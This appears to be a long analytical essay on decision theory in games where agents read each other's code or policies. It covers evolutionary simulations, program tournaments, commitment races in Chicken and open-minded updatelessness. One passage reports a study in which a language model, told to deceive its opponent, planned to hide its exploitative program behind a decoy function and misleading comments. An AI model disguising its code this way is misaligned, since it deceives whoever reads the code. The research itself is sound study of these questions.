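The first is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 7 each and two defectors get 4 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. A third of the agents follow CDT and so always defect, a third always cooperate, and a third follow FDT. Before moving, each agent sees a signal of its opponent's type. The signal is right 90% of the time and otherwise shows one of the other two types at random.

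Only the FDT agents use the signal. With these payoffs, cooperating gains an FDT agent 3 points if its opponent is another FDT agent that has also read it correctly, because both then cooperate instead of both defecting. In every other case cooperating loses it 3 points. It therefore cooperates when it sees an FDT signal and the chance of a correct mutual reading is above one half. At the start that chance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. These are the average payoffs in the first generation:

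| Type | Against CDT | Against unconditional cooperators | Against FDT | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 1 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| FDT | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.7 | 6.8 |

FDT agents do slightly worse than CDT agents against the first two types because they sometimes cooperate by mistake, but they gain more than this back when they meet each other.

Topper simulated a population of 10,000 agents. In each generation, the agents paired off at random 100 times and accumulated payoffs. Then 1% of them reproduced, 1% died, and 0.1% switched to a random type. Higher payoffs made agents more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. FDT agents came to dominate the population, and did so again in six runs with randomly chosen prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

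When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents never cooperated, so they spread no faster than CDT agents. At about 65%, they eventually took over. At the start, a 65% signal gives two FDT agents only a 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%, chance of reading each other correctly. But unconditional cooperators soon die out, and once the population is half CDT and half FDT, an FDT signal is right about 79% of the time. This raises the chance to 0.79 × 0.65, or 51%, which is just enough for FDT agents to cooperate.

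Topper also started with about nine CDT agents for every FDT agent. FDT still won, but only because of random switching, without which the ratio stayed at about nine to one. Random switching gradually raised the number of FDT agents until the two groups were about equal, and only then did FDT agents start cooperating and pull ahead. This is expected with a signal of about 65%. With a 90% signal, cooperation should be worthwhile for FDT agents once they make up about 6.5% of the population, so they would not need random switching.

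The most important omission is faked signals. Suppose we add a type that looks like an FDT agent but always defects. Against FDT agents it would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, while FDT agents average only 6.7 against each other, so it would spread at their expense. In a population of only these two types, an FDT agent that knew the proportions would stop cooperating once FDT agents fell below about 56%, and then everyone would get 4. Friedman and Singh raised the same problem about people who look vengeful but never take revenge. Topper's result therefore shows that FDT agents prosper when others can recognise them and impostors can't pass for them.

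### Transparent boxes and a guessing game

In Topper's second game, each agent faces the transparent Newcomb problem. The first box holds 1,000, the second holds 10,000 or nothing, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. FDT agents averaged 9,910 and CDT agents 1,100. FDT spread so fast that after 200 generations, even a population that began with only CDT agents looked the same as populations that began with other mixes.

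Topper then drew the rewards and the predictor's accuracy at random. Write H for the larger reward, L for the smaller and p for the accuracy. Leaving the smaller reward is the better policy when

H/L > p/(2p − 1).

FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs, and the lowest accuracy among those three was 68.9%. At that accuracy, H must be 1.82 times as large as L for an FDT agent to take only one box, while at 99% it needs to be only about 1% larger. When H is too small, an FDT agent takes both boxes too, and the two types do equally well.

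Topper hoped an experiment would settle what philosophical argument had not, but agents in the simulation reproduce according to their average payoff, the measure FDT's defenders already prefer. Schwarz, who rejects that measure, could accept that one-boxers outbreed two-boxers and still deny that leaving the $1,000 is rational. The simulation is better evidence about which agents would become common than about which are rational. Adding EDT would have made it more informative. An EDT agent cooperates with its twin but takes both transparent boxes, so it might have kept up with FDT in the first game and fallen behind in the second.

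The third game is less convincing. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and those closest to two-thirds of the average do best. Some agents guess at random. Topper's FDT agents take every type's guess into account, including their own, while CDT agents leave other CDT agents out of the calculation. With equal numbers of each type, CDT agents guess 23.68 and FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two-thirds of the average. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

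However, CDT doesn't require an agent to ignore the other CDT agents. A CDT agent can't influence their guesses, but it can predict them, and if it predicted them correctly it would also guess 21.05. Topper acknowledges that this model of CDT is rather shallow. The agents also don't read each other, so the game has little bearing on how readable agents fare.

### Cooperation when programs only partly recognise each other

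Duclaux and colleagues also varied how much the players can learn about each other, but their players are programs with fixed rules rather than agents that follow a decision theory. Four of the eight programs are an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, DupocBot and CupodBot. The other four simulate how the opponent would treat some third program and base their move on the result. TitForTatBot, for example, copies whatever the opponent would do to an unconditional cooperator. Each player scores 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the cooperator scores −1.

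To see which programs would spread, they used *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of a large population in which successful types multiply. If a program has share x of the population, its share changes at the rate

x × (its average payoff − the population's average payoff).

Programs that earn more than average become more common, and those that earn less become rarer. Unlike Topper's simulation, this model has no random deaths or switches of type.

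When every program could read its opponent's exact code, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. In 955 of them, the survivors were DupocBot, TitForTatBot and the unconditional cooperator. The unconditional cooperators survive because the other two make defection unprofitable. A defector gets 3 from an unconditional cooperator and nothing from DupocBot or TitForTatBot, so it averages less than the 2 from mutual cooperation as long as unconditional cooperators make up less than two-thirds of the population. The unconditional cooperators free-ride on this deterrence, much as Gauthier's broad compliers do among narrow compliers.

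To model partial information, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program a set of probabilities over the eight programs instead of its opponent's code, with higher probabilities for programs that resemble the actual opponent. One version counts programs as alike if they make the same moves against the same opponents, and the other if few edits would turn one's code into the other's.

A program works out which of the eight it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them, then adds up the probabilities it assigns to facing each of those. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, called its caution. With a caution of 0.8, it cooperates only if it assigns at least an 80% probability to facing a program it would cooperate with.

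The amount of information is the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. At 0% a program learns nothing, and at 100% it knows exactly which program it is facing. At 50%, about as much uncertainty remains as if it had to guess among three equally likely programs. Duclaux and colleagues raised this share one percentage point at a time and recorded when a fully cooperative equilibrium first appeared:

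| Caution | Information needed, similarity of moves | Information needed, similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 79% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and similarity judged by moves, every equilibrium at 47% information is mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations almost always end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycle endlessly among four programs and both players cooperate about 20% of the time.

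Programs can cooperate without knowing each other perfectly, unless they insist on certainty. But less cautious programs are easier to exploit. Unlike the original DupocBot, a version that acts on probabilities can mistake a defector for a cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues measured how often both players cooperate, but not how much trusting programs lose. In each simulation, all the programs were equally cautious, so it is unclear whether trusting programs would survive alongside warier ones.

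The thresholds rest on a further assumption about DupocBot's results against two of the simulating programs. Those results depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, which also leaves PrudentBot's behaviour with a limited search undecided. The table assumes that the short proofs DupocBot would need do not exist. If they do, 95.9% of populations still reach full cooperation when programs can read exact code, but more information doesn't always help when programs have only partial information. At high levels of caution, cooperation can appear at a low level of information, vanish as information increases, and then return.

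Adding hostile readers made a small difference. Duclaux and colleagues introduced two "troll" programs, each of which cooperates with everyone except one named program. With both trolls present and exact code visible, 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation. The troll that targets DupocBot cooperates even with unconditional defectors, so they gain 3 from it while DupocBot gains nothing. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, this is unfair to DupocBot, because the troll responds to DupocBot's code rather than its behavior.

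### Programs written by language models

Researchers chose the programs in the studies above, but in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write them. They first tested whether models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They asked the models whether each of 239 published strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly about 88% of the time when the names of the strategies were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

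For the main experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used Kimi-K2, an open-weight model from 2025. Two copies each wrote a program, and the programs played ten rounds, during which they could inspect each other's current code. The models then saw the results and each other's code before writing new versions. This cycle ran ten times, and the experiment was repeated ten times for each pairing.

One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

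Each model was told either to maximise its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible while defending itself, or to mislead its opponent whenever that would help. All three kinds generally scored best against the cooperative models. The other two kinds exploited the cooperative models moderately, but the models told to deceive did not substantially outscore their opponents.

In the Coin Game, one deceptive model noticed from its opponent's code that the opponent always moved towards a coin by a fixed rule and took no real account of what it read. This made the opponent easy to exploit. The model planned a program that would predict the opponent's next square and pick the best reply. It also planned to disguise this as a simple greedy rule, with a decoy function and misleading comments, but the finished program contained neither.

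During play, the programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards, though the models kept adapting to what they had seen. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used GPT-4o as a judge, and it classed only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. The code mostly became more complex in the Coin Game, but it became simpler in the prisoner's dilemma as the models settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

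Tit-for-tat needs no access to anyone's code. In a repeated game, a program can punish a defection in the next round, which gives even a CDT agent a causal reason to cooperate. The results therefore provide little evidence about one-shot games in which counterparties read an agent's decision procedure. They don't compare decision theories either, because the three groups differed in the goals the models were given, not in how the models weighed their options.

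Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs. In the Coin Game, models that simply maximised their score displaced the other two kinds from any starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative models was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

Another test came closer to the CliqueBot problem, in which a trivial difference in code destroys cooperation. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs, and the programs then played 20 rounds. Across ten runs, they cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases, so small differences in the code evidently did not stop them. However, the instructions asked both copies for this kind of program and suggested cooperating at first, so the test shows that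 models can write such programs, but not that they would choose to.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2020 experiment by Hutter in which learning agents that could see each other's strategies failed to reach cooperative equilibria. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* reports that language models wrote good replies to each other's code, but in shared-interest games, where a player gains nothing by exploiting the other.

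### Learning to cooperate and resisting exploitation

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, offer one explanation of when transparent learners cooperate. Each player in their model sets a number, and the chance that a player cooperates is

σ(own number + γ × opponent's number),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ measures how strongly players respond to each other's settings. At γ = 0 nobody reads anybody. Both players start near zero, where each cooperates about half the time, and repeatedly adjust their own number in whichever direction raises their own payoff.

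Take the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. When a player raises his number, he becomes more likely to cooperate, which costs him 1.5 points per unit of probability. His opponent also becomes more likely to cooperate, by γ times as much, and that is worth 3.5 points per unit. He therefore moves towards cooperation if 3.5γ > 1.5, that is, if γ exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. For any symmetric game of this kind, with T for exploiting, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being exploited, the threshold is

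γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S),

provided the denominator is positive. The players count only what their own number brings about, so this is the kind of reasoning a CDT author uses when she chooses a program to submit.

Cooperation that learners reach in this way may still be exploitable. Suppose γ is 0.8, numbers can range from −5 to 5, and two players who started at the same number have both climbed to 5. They almost always cooperate and get about 3 each. If one drops his number straight to −5, his own chance of cooperating falls to 27%, but his opponent's falls only to 73%, and he averages about 3.5. He would not find this by making small changes that raise his payoff, because lowering his number slightly from 5 reduces it. With γ at 1.5, the same drop gets him only about 0.3, because his opponent now nearly always defects while he mostly cooperates.

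Todorov and colleagues likewise distinguish the direction in which players first learn from whether the result is an equilibrium. They give an example with weaker coupling in which the result is not an equilibrium. Players must respond to each other more strongly to deter exploitation than to start cooperating.

Players may also fail to learn to respond to each other. When Todorov and colleagues let players learn the coupling as well, those that began above the threshold reached high payoffs, but those that began with no response to each other did not reliably do so.

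### Readers that set prices or make threats

None of these studies includes a reader that names a price or threatens anyone. Topper's predictor fills boxes by a fixed rule and has nothing to gain. The readers in the other studies choose how to play a game but cannot propose terms.

Adding such readers could reverse Topper's result. If every agent met the decent driver, Topper's reproduction rules would soon eliminate FDT passengers who wrongly believed her terms were fixed, though not those who understood how she set her prices. If agents instead met mechanical blackmailers who never erred, FDT would spread. A simulation that varied both the mix of drivers and blackmailers and how much agents knew about it would test much more directly whether FDT can be exploited.

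## Chicken between agents that settle their policies in advance

When two of Topper's FDT agents recognised each other in a prisoner's dilemma, they had nothing to quarrel about, since both preferred cooperating together to defecting together. Agents that settle their policies in advance have more trouble with each other when each wants the other to give way. The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves alone loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash. Biologists call the same game Hawk-Dove, where a Hawk keeps going and a Dove swerves. These are the payoffs, with the row player's first:

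| | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Hawk | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The best reply to a Dove is Hawk, which gets 4 instead of 3, and the best reply to a Hawk is Dove, which gets 1 instead of 0. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one player plays Hawk and the other plays Dove, and each player prefers the one where it plays Hawk. Against a stranger who can't read it, an agent following any of the three theories plays Hawk if it thinks the stranger is more than 50% likely to play Dove.

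### A reader that moves first

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, analyse a version in which a reader predicts the agent perfectly and moves first. The agent sees this move before making its own, so its policy consists of a reply to Dove and a reply to Hawk. With the payoffs above, the four possible policies have these results:

| Reply to Dove | Reply to Hawk | Reader plays | Agent gets | Reader gets |
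|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | Dove | Hawk | 1 | 4 |
| Hawk | Dove | Hawk | 1 | 4 |
| Dove | Hawk | Dove | 3 | 3 |
| Hawk | Hawk | Dove | 4 | 1 |

A CDT agent makes the best reply to whatever move it sees, which is the policy in the second row. An EDT agent does the same, because it can already see the reader's move and its own reply is no further evidence about that move. The reader foresees this and plays Hawk, so either agent gets 1. An FDT agent that chooses its whole policy picks the last row and gets 4. Topper calls this costless commitment, since the agent needs no equivalent of the hitchhiker's bank order. A CDT agent would give up as much as 3 units of payoff to bind itself to Hawk, if it could do so before the reader looked.

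An EDT agent would also pay up to 3 for a blindfold, for the same reason as with transparent boxes. Once blindfolded, it would expect 4 from Hawk and 1 from Dove. A blindfolded CDT agent could choose either move. If it is confident that it will play Hawk, it expects the reader to play Dove, so Hawk is the better choice. If it is confident that it will play Dove, it expects the reader to play Hawk, so Dove is better. Both beliefs are stable, and CDT does not favour the one that yields 4.

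The FDT agent gets its 4 only because the reader responds to what it reads. Macé and colleagues add a "crazy" type that plays Hawk whatever the agent would do, like the blackmailers who threaten people without reading them. If the agent meets this type with probability c, always playing Hawk averages 4(1 − c), while yielding to Hawks gets 1 from both types. Always playing Hawk is therefore better when c is below 3/4. In Macé and colleagues' version, where a crash is ten times as bad as yielding, it is better only when c is below 1/10.

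Even a sane counterpart can make itself unresponsive by refusing to look. If one driver visibly puts on a blindfold, the other gains nothing by throwing out his own steering wheel. If both wear blindfolds, they are playing ordinary Chicken, which has an equilibrium where each plays Hawk half the time and averages 2. That is twice what an agent that reads its opponent's policy gets against an FDT agent that always plays Hawk.

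### When both of them commit

Now suppose that both players can read and both can commit. If an agent reads its counterpart and makes the best reply, the counterpart can read that too and play Hawk, so the agent gets 1. If the agent instead commits to Hawk without reading, it gets 4 if its counterpart yields and 0 if it doesn't. Write q for the agent's prior probability that the other will yield. Committing is worth 4q, so the agent commits when

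4q > 1, that is, when q > 1/4.

Two agents that each start with q = 1/2 both commit. Each expects to average 2, and both get 0.

This calculation slightly undervalues reading, because some counterparts play Dove whatever happens, and an agent that reads one of them can play Hawk and get 4. If half of the counterparts who would yield are of this kind, reading is worth 1 + 1.5q and the threshold rises to 0.4, but agents with q = 1/2 still commit and crash.

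Daniel Kokotajlo described the general pattern in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). Agents that care only about consequences are both bullies and cowards, he argues, because they threaten anyone who might give in and give in to anyone who has already committed. Each therefore wants to commit before learning what the other has committed to. The outcome depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, which can differ from the order of events. A driver who will throw out his steering wheel next week has already won if his opponent foresees it today and decides to swerve.

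FDT does not prevent the crash. An FDT agent needs beliefs about how other agents' behaviour depends on its own output, and if its prior is that a stranger is 50% likely to yield to a committed Hawk, it will commit to Hawk. It will wait to learn more only if its prior favours waiting. A CDT agent that sees its opponent commit to Hawk yields and gets 1, while an FDT agent that commits at the same time as its opponent gets 0. The FDT agent would have yielded if it had known that its opponent never would, but an agent that waits to find this out gives up the chance to commit first.

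FDT does help when the two agents are copies. FDT and EDT agents cooperate with their copies, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma, so both play Dove and get 3 each. Even a modest chance of meeting a copy is enough. Suppose the opponent is a copy with probability s and otherwise a stranger who yields to a committed Hawk half the time. The expected payoff is 2(1 − s) for Hawk and 3s + (1 − s) for Dove, so the agent plays Dove if s is above 1/4. But two FDT agents with different code and different priors are not copies, so they may still crash.

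Demski thinks badly chosen priors are only part of the difficulty. His *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* discusses updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT that selects whole policies. A UDT agent wants the option of moving first in every game, so that everyone else has to react to its policy. This succeeds against agents that update, but two UDT agents have to settle their policies simultaneously, as if each were writing its decision on a slip of paper without seeing the other's. A single agent can coordinate what it does in different situations because it makes all its plans from the same prior, but two agents may not share a prior. A complete policy is also harder to choose than a single act, and what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision" leaves the agents less time to choose it.

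He tentatively concludes that agents have to learn which equilibrium they are in, from real or imagined experience. He thinks this is true even of FairBot, whose search for a proof resembles an imagined repeated game in which it cooperates as long as the other player has never defected. But repetition allows many equilibria, and some are bad. In repeated Chicken, for example, one player may learn to always yield.

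Experience would correct the agents' priors without stopping the crashes. Suppose that in some population committed Hawks meet agents that make best replies, and that when two of the latter meet, one yields to the other, for an average of 2.5. If committed Hawks earn more than the rest, they become more common until the two types do equally well. With share x of the population committed, that happens when

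4(1 − x) = x + 2.5(1 − x), which gives x = 60%.

Everyone then averages 1.6, and 36% of all meetings end in a crash. Each agent can know these figures exactly and still have no reason to change.

### Learning agents in both games

Hutter's *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) compares Chicken with the prisoner's dilemma experimentally. Each agent could predict how its opponent would act against it and base its own move on the prediction. To avoid an endless regress of predictions, each had at least a 0.1% chance of moving without predicting. "Naive" learners adjusted their behaviour in whatever direction raised their own payoff. Others also considered how an adjustment would affect the opponent's next one, and Hutter varied how far ahead they assumed the opponent would move.

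In the prisoner's dilemma, naive learners ended up always defecting, which fits the failure to cooperate that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention. But learners that moderately anticipated their opponents averaged 29.8, when mutual cooperation was worth 30. Stronger anticipation brought no advantage over these learners, so someone choosing a learner to submit would have little reason to go beyond moderate anticipation.

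In Chicken, the payoffs were 40 for a lone Hawk, 0 for a lone Dove, 30 each for two Doves and −30 each for two Hawks. When two naive learners played each other, one always ended up as the Hawk and the other as the Dove, so they averaged 20. Two learners with moderate anticipation averaged 21.2, still far below the 30 that two Doves would get. A moderate learner took nearly everything when its opponent anticipated more strongly, for example 39.4 against 1.0. In one pairing, the winner gradually stopped predicting its opponent and just played Hawk, in effect committing itself to Hawk.

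With a simplified version of the learning rule and strong anticipation, both learners could end up as Hawks, each expecting its own persistence to make the other swerve. These learners follow none of the three decision theories, but they crash for the same reason as two agents whose q is too high. The experiment also suggests that results from the prisoner's dilemma, including the robust cooperation of programs like FairBot, are a poor guide to games where the players want different equilibria.

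### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto argues that Chicken is one instance of a trade-off that no decision theory removes. An agent that lets its act depend on information can make the best reply to what it learns, but anyone who foresees the dependence can exploit it. Ignoring the information prevents this exploitation but leaves the agent relying entirely on its prior. In Chicken, an agent that makes best replies never crashes, but it gets 1 against an opponent that reads its policy. An agent committed to Hawk gets 4 if its prior was right and 0 if it was wrong.

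An agent can't protect itself by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. That decision would depend on everything the agent had learned, so a counterparty that reads the agent could exploit the decision instead. If the decision didn't depend on the information, the agent would be ignoring what it had learned. An agent can also be affected without watching its opponent. Thinking about what a sensible opponent would do is already a rough way of predicting it, and the agent may come to regret having thought that far.

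Soto concludes that no rule independent of an agent's beliefs settles which information it should respond to. Many possible agents update on some information and ignore the rest, and each prior will favour a different one. Two agents with different priors may therefore choose incompatible policies even though both reason correctly.

It is also unclear which kind of agent would last longer. Suppose q really is 1/2, so that committing averages 2 per game and replying gets 1. If a crash is fatal, an agent that commits in ten games in a row has about a one in a thousand chance of surviving. Soto compares such agents to gamblers who maximise their expected wealth and go broke. But agents that always yield could lose most of their resources to bullies, and Soto does not claim to know which effect is larger.

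### Making commitment unprofitable

Yudkowsky rejects the idea that an updateless agent would be afraid to learn. Such an agent can learn anything and then act as its earlier self would have wanted it to act on learning that. Information could hurt it only if someone punished it for knowing, and he thinks the punisher would normally lose by doing so. He is right that an FDT agent doesn't need to avoid information, since the agent in the last row of the table of policies sees a Hawk and still plays Hawk. Soto agrees, but replies that this only moves the choice earlier, because the earlier self must still decide, using only its prior, whether the act should depend on the information.

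Yudkowsky also thinks that races to commit happen only between agents that respond foolishly to a committed opponent. He invented timeless decision theory because he doubted that two highly intelligent agents who understood each other would have to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and he suggests being just as suspicious of the claim that they would have to race. He thinks a capable agent should respond to commitments in a way that gives nobody a reason to make them. His rule of sometimes refusing unfair offers in the ultimatum game is based on this idea.

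In Chicken, the agent could play Dove with anyone who plays Dove, and answer a committed Hawk with Hawk some of the time. Write h for how often it does so. The committed Hawk averages 4(1 − h), but would have got 3 by playing Dove. Committing therefore stops being profitable when

4(1 − h) < 3, that is, when h > 1/4.

The "quarter rule" does worse than always yielding against a Hawk that never reads anybody. The agent yields slightly less than three-quarters of the time and gets about 0.75, whereas it would get 1 by yielding every time. The following table compares the rule with the two simpler policies.

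| Counterpart | Best reply | Always Hawk | Quarter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader that plays whatever pays it most | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hawk that never reads | 1 | 0 | about 0.75 |
| Agent with the same policy | 2.5 if one yields | 0 | 3 |

Suppose an agent will meet only the first two kinds of counterpart, and that a share r of them are readers. The quarter rule averages 3r + 0.75(1 − r), which beats making best replies when r is above 1/9, so it is worth adopting even if most Hawks never read anyone. But always playing Hawk averages 4r, which is better still when r is above 3/7, or about 43%. An FDT agent that expects to meet mostly readers who yield will therefore always play Hawk instead of following the quarter rule. The prospect of meeting other agents that follow the rule would stop it, because playing Hawk against them would earn it slightly less than 3 each time.

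The quarter rule is thus a good policy among agents that mostly use it, but FDT does not by itself lead a population to adopt it. Even after a population has adopted the rule, agents that make best replies can multiply without doing worse, because they also get 3 from those who follow it. As they multiply, always playing Hawk becomes profitable again. Gauthier's narrow compliers have the same problem with people who accept unfair terms.

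### Rewarding fair counterparts

A reply to Soto's argument develops the quarter rule into a general procedure. It treats the choice of a decision theory as a move in the game and judges it by how others will respond. An agent should first try to agree with its counterpart on an outcome that is good for both, perhaps through mutual proofs of the kind FairBot uses. If that fails, the agent should do as well for itself as it can while keeping the counterpart's average payoff below what the fair outcome would have given the counterpart. The shortfall should grow as the counterpart departs further from fairness, so that the counterpart always gains by moving towards it. In Chicken, to hold a committed Hawk to 2.8 instead of 3, the agent would have to play Hawk 30% of the time and would get 0.7.

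The first step works only if both agents have compatible ideas of fairness. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, each considers the other a bully.

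The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can differ considerably. Suppose that both parties get 0 without a deal, and that a deal can give the first party any amount x up to 10 and the second 10 − x/2. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, so it gives the first party 10 and the second 5, for a product of 50. Each party could get at most 10, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them equal amounts, about 6.67 each. If the first party insists on its Nash share and the second on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, no deal satisfies both, although each is following a respectable theory of fairness.

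Soto makes a similar objection to Yudkowsky. An agent can punish unfair demands to shape its counterpart's incentives, but the counterpart can also punish it for having the wrong standard of fairness, and it isn't obvious which of them should adapt. Yudkowsky answers that sufficiently capable agents won't play a game in which whoever reasons at the higher level wins, and that he would refuse bad offers from anyone who tried. Soto grants that such agents could exist but sees no reason to expect most capable agents to share this attitude. Greater intelligence may not help either. It makes tasks of fixed difficulty easier, but beating an equally intelligent opponent doesn't get easier as both players improve.

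Yudkowsky has since acknowledged a basic structural problem that he doesn't know how to resolve, and says he was describing properties a solution should have. Kokotajlo suspects there may be no simple decision procedure that copes well with many different agents learning about each other and making commitments. He thinks many people, with their inherited habits and norms about promises, bullying and fairness, might do better than the best procedure in the family that includes CDT, EDT and UDT.

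If agents can't avoid incompatible commitments, they may still be able to limit the damage. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, pursues changes to how parties bargain that would make every party better off if all adopted them. In Chicken, two agents might agree that if both commit to Hawk, they will replace the crash with a scuffle that leaves each with 0.5. That helps only if they commit no more often than before. With the agreement, committing would be worth 4q + 0.5(1 − q), so the threshold would fall from 1/4 to 1/7, and an agent with q = 0.2 that would have yielded would now play Hawk. The agreement therefore has to leave the agents' other choices unchanged, which may be hard to arrange when agents use this kind of calculation to choose their policies.

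### Updating on computations but not on observations

Another proposal is that an agent should update on whatever it works out by thinking, but not on what it observes. Such an agent would still pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because it learns by observation that it has reached the city and so does not update on that fact. It would also never have a motive to stop thinking.

Under the proposal, an agent updates on computations but not on events such as coin tosses. A standard puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows the difference. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she pays the agent $1,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid after heads. A policy of paying averages 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450, so an agent that doesn't update on the coin pays after heads. If she instead uses the trillionth digit of pi,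 with an even digit counting as heads, the policy looks just as good before anyone calculates the digit. But an agent that updates on computations will refuse to pay once it has worked out that the digit is even. The proposal's defender accepts this loss because such cases are probably rare and the agent could sometimes commit to paying beforehand.

In Chicken, being the better predictor can be a disadvantage. A commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* described a version of UDT that looks for proofs about what its opponent will do and swerves unless it can prove that the opponent will swerve. Another commenter asked what a human should do against such a program if it had vastly more computing power and could simulate him. The human should drive straight. The program will predict this, treat it as a fact, and swerve, so the human gets 4 and the program gets 1. The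 first commenter had argued that UDT's willingness to crash could deter a smart opponent from turning himself into a madman, but this program would swerve instead.

The proposal's one large advantage is that an agent that works out its opponent's commitment in time will yield and get 1 instead of 0. Soto mainly doubts whether other agents would also give up the benefits of exploiting what their opponents work out. If they didn't, agents that followed the proposal would keep yielding to them.

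Soto also doubts that computations can be sharply separated from observations. Someone who reads a sum off a calculator learns a mathematical fact by looking at a screen. In Chicken, a driver might see her opponent throw out his steering wheel, or she might deduce from his source code that he will. Under the proposal, she would stick to her earlier policy in the first case, even if that meant crashing, and swerve in the second. It is hard to see why she should act differently depending on how she learned the same fact.

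### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

So far, the agents have had a prior over everything that could happen, but a real agent that commits early will have failed to think of some possibilities. Macé and colleagues ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of one after committing. A "closed-minded" agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its policy. An "open-minded" agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of, and switches to the policy that this prior favours, as far as its past acts still allow. This differs from ordinary updating because the agent constructs a new prior that includes something the old one left out, rather than conditioning on what it has seen.

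In their example, Alice plays Chicken against the reader that moves first, and it has never occurred to her that some readers are crazy and play Hawk whatever she would do. She adopts the policy of always playing Hawk and expects the reader to play Dove. Instead, she sees the reader play Hawk, and now it occurs to her that the reader might be crazy.

Suppose she decides that she should have given crazy readers a probability of 80% from the start. With this section's payoffs, always playing Hawk would then average 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, less than the 1 she gets by yielding to a Hawk, so she yields. But a sane reader can foresee this. If he plays Dove, she never thinks of crazy readers and plays Hawk, so he gets 1. If he plays Hawk, she thinks of them and yields, so he gets 4. He therefore plays Hawk, and her open-mindedness reduces her payoff against him from 4 to 1.

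Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable in this sense if some adversary does best by making it aware of something, and the agent's revised policy then does worse against that adversary than its old policy would have. They show that an agent cannot in general be both unexploitable and optimal by the prior it now thinks it should have had. If Alice refuses to yield, the sane reader leaves her alone and she gets 4, but she crashes into every crazy reader. When 80% of readers are crazy, remaining closed-minded gains her 3 in a fifth of cases and loses her 1 in the rest, an average loss of 0.2.

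Macé and colleagues consider a compromise agent that is open-minded except where that would make it exploitable. In Alice's case, this agent always plays Hawk, even though it now thinks a different policy would have been better. They prefer the agent that is optimal and sometimes exploited. On these figures they seem right, because the compromise causes Alice a larger average loss than the one it prevents. This depends on her new prior. If she puts the probability of a crazy reader at 50%, always playing Hawk is worth 2 and she has no reason to yield, so the sane reader gains nothing by alarming her.

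Kokotajlo objects that open-mindedness doesn't end the race, because agents can now compete to influence which possibilities others think of. An agent might act crazy just to make others revise their priors and give in. The reply was that an agent fully aware of crazy readers from the start would also have yielded, so discovering them late leaves it no worse off. This is a fair defence of the revised policy, but it doesn't remove the incentive to act crazy. The gain from acting crazy depends on the prior probability that the newly aware agent gives to real craziness, and Macé and colleagues leave open how it should choose that prior.

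Macé and colleagues suggest three circumstances in which an open-minded agent might have reason to make itself closed-minded: when reconsidering takes too much computation, when it expects to acquire beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, and when others would respond better to a closed-minded agent. The third could easily arise in Chicken, because a commitment deters only counterparties who can read it, and they can simulate a fixed policy more easily than one that changes with each new idea.
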